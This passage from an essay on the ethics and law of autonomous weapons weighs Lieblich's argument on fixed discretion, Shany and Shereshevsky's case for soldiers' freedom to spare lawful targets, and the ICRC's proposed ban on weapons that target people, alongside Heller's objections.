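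Premise 2 comes from administrative law, the law on how officials use their powers. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, a British case about industrial grants. The ministry refused grants for any item that cost less than £25, and the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges let the ministry keep its policy as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Lieblich reads the First Additional Protocol's duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians as a similar demand on armies. One reason for the demand is respect for the person affected, and another is that nobody can foresee everything.

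The case suggests that fixed rules are acceptable as long as somebody can still respond to new facts. A munition with a working link could meet this standard if a person could call off its attacks. Without a link, it can respond only to the kinds of facts its makers prepared it for, so the driver of the radar truck cannot tell it that there are children in the back.

Lieblich considers three possible solutions. First, Schmitt and Thurnher say that programmers exercise discretion when they write the code, but Lieblich answers that this is exactly what it means to fix discretion in advance. Second, the commander might exercise discretion at launch. Lieblich thinks a weapon simple enough for a commander to predict exactly would be too simple to follow the law, and a more sophisticated one would be too hard to predict. Third, engineers could program the weapon to stop whenever a case was too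 complex, but Lieblich replies that recognising a complex case already takes discretion. This reply is strong because the evacuation truck looks like an ordinary target to every sensor on the munition.

The second reply is too sweeping. A simple and predictable weapon can be lawful in a simple place, such as an empty stretch of sea. Lieblich thinks that attacks require some discretion even where only enemy fighters are present, for example to notice that someone can no longer fight. No discretion would be needed if the fighters' status alone made them targets, but the usual moral justification for killing soldiers is that they are a threat. This argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, because its target is not a person whose circumstances must be considered.

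Militaries have also long used weapons that commit them in advance. According to Heller, a cruise missile may fly for up to 15 minutes after launch, and civilians can arrive at the target in that time. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, goes after any submarine in range. But a munition that searches for six hours commits its users for 24 times as long as the missile, and over a much larger area. A military can shorten the time between the last human decision and the strike by limiting the search time or keeping a link through which a person can cancel the attack.

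Those constraints reduce the problem but do not remove it, and more detailed targeting rules could make it worse by deciding even more cases in advance. Lieblich limits the conclusion to machines that lack true discretion, so it would not apply to a machine that could reconsider its instructions as people do. For now, the remaining option is to keep a person who can decide at the last moment. It is less clear whether the law already requires this, because the analogy with administrative law extends the treaty's words well beyond what states have agreed.

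### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. They still see a loss:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to.
2. A soldier can therefore choose to spare a lawful target, and this choice is part of what keeps war human.
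3. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever its program tells it to attack.
4. Therefore replacing the soldier with the weapon removes the choice, even if the weapon never breaks the law.

Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, but he did not fire. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", he wrote, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shooting him would have been legal, as it would have been in the other cases Michael Walzer collects, in which soldiers spared enemies they caught bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun.

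Autonomous weapons that break the law less often than soldiers do could still kill more people. In a made-up example, troops meet 1,000 enemy soldiers whom they may lawfully kill. They spare 20 of them and kill 10 civilians by mistake, so they kill 990 people in all. Autonomous weapons in their place make half as many mistakes but spare nobody, so they kill 1,005. Shany and Shereshevsky fear this on a larger scale, with armies always using all the force that the law permits against every lawful target.

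Arkin's governor lets the robot fire only when its orders require the attack, which shows how a designer can turn a permission into an order. This prevents attacks that nobody ordered, but it also means that the robot can never spare a lawful target whom it has orders to attack.

Designers could program mercy into the system by forbidding attacks on soldiers who are asleep, unarmed or undressed, just as rules of engagement already forbid much that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this would weaken their legal argument, but they see few signs that any state plans to do it. They are less sure that it would answer their argument about choice, because the mercy would also be programmed.

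That second argument is harder to assess. Shany and Shereshevsky value choice even when a soldier spares someone on a whim, because it leaves the outcome open. An engineer could also leave the outcome open by programming the weapon to spare one lawful target in 50 at random. This would save as many lives as the soldiers in the example, but very few people would think it restored a human element to the fighting. The value of choice must therefore lie in somebody recognising the enemy as a person and acting on that recognition. This is closer to the argument about right reasons than Shany and Shereshevsky suggest.

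Heller doubts that compassion does more good than harm in war. It comes from the same human nature as anger and stress, which Heller thinks take far more lives than compassion saves, and it can lead to bad decisions. Heller also mentions the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that being killed by a person may be worse than being killed by a machine, because the victim knows that the killer could show pity and does not. Shany and Shereshevsky think the possibility of pity gives the victim hope. Different victims would probably feel differently.

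How much mercy an army loses by using autonomous weapons depends on how it fights. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell was close enough to an enemy soldier to see him holding up his trousers as he ran, and didn't shoot. Crews who operate artillery, submarines or anti-missile guns rarely or never get such a chance to spare someone, so replacing them with autonomous weapons would remove little mercy. A drone following one man across a field can show him on camera waving his arms or praying, and a pilot watching could let him go. Requiring a human decision achieves the most in cases like this, provided that the pilot has time to look and permission to refuse.

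Soldiers can also refuse their own commanders. A government that wants to attack its own people needs thousands of soldiers to agree, but with obedient weapons it would need only someone with control of the software. A constraint against attacking civilians would help as long as the government could not remove it. A machine with moral autonomy could refuse as soldiers do, but as Bellaby fears, it might also refuse a lawful order to defend a town. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that giving up human choice might be justified if weapons dramatically outperformed soldiers and greatly reduced suffering.

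### Dignity and weapons that target people

ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that target people. The blog belongs to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has made the same proposal to governments. One argument for the ban rests on human dignity:

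1. Nobody may treat a human being as a mere object.
2. A weapon that picks out a person by matching sensor data treats that person as a mere object, because nothing in the process recognises a human being.
3. Therefore it is wrong to kill people with such weapons, however accurate they are.
4. States should ban weapons whose purpose is to kill people in this way.

An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), Owuamanam, a Jesuit who works in humanitarian aid, warns that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build such weapons or resist them.

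Heller answers that the argument is far too broad. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see faces either, and most drone strikes have targeted groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern. A victim of a long-range attack cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Some victims might prefer a machine, which would not kill them out of hatred for their race or religion. Heller concludes that dignity gives no special reason to object to autonomy.

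Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who fires at an area without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone, whereas a machine does not. But the commander who launches an autonomous weapon can understand this equally well. Sparrow, who argues in *Robots and Respect* that these weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, accepts that one might also see the robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill somebody. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity can still say that pattern-based drone strikes are also wrong and that armies should not extend the practice. This position is consistent, but it extends the objection from autonomous weapons to much of modern warfare.

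Heller admits that no evidence can refute someone who would accept more deaths to keep machines from killing, because that view rests on a premise one either shares or doesn't. Lieblich, who opposes autonomous weapons, also finds this position awkward, since it means choosing a greater loss of life over a smaller one only because the smaller one involves a machine.

The ICRC's proposal rests on predictions about what the weapons would do, as well as on dignity. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warns of danger to fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and of breaches of the rule against giving "no quarter", which means leaving no survivors. It also expects the weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. Evidence could change these predictions. A weapon that reliably recognised surrender would address the first concern, but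 a rule that suits a battlefield would still be wrong for a street protest.

The proposed ban is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. According to Al-Monitor (2026), an ICRC official stressed that the organisation wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. The ban is itself a value constraint, since it removes people from the list of permitted targets and leaves ships, radars and missiles on it. It would not restrict the Phalanx gun, but it would have forbidden the drone attack near Bakhmut if the drones selected the soldiers they killed.

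The legal reasons support a ban of this kind better than the argument from dignity does. The ban would allow the radar-hunting munition because it targets an object, but the munition may kill the radar's crew. Its sensors do not detect them, and killing them this way hardly shows them more respect than using a weapon that identifies them as soldiers. Someone who takes premise 2 seriously should want to protect the crew as well, and would have to restrict most attacks on occupied vehicles and buildings. The danger to people who surrender is a clearer reason to ban targeting people but not objects, because a soldier on foot can surrender at any moment and a radar cannot.

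Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but argues that it would not be enough, because autonomous weapons raise other urgent concerns. For example, a weapon designed to attack army trucks can still mistake a school bus for one. The ban would also have a drawback if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, as Arkin forecasts, because armies would still have to send soldiers, with all the weaknesses that Heller describes. Heller argues that the duty to spare civilians would then require states to use the machines. A treaty could allow for this by requiring states to review the ban after a fixed number of years, using evidence from trials in which people and machines faced the same cases.
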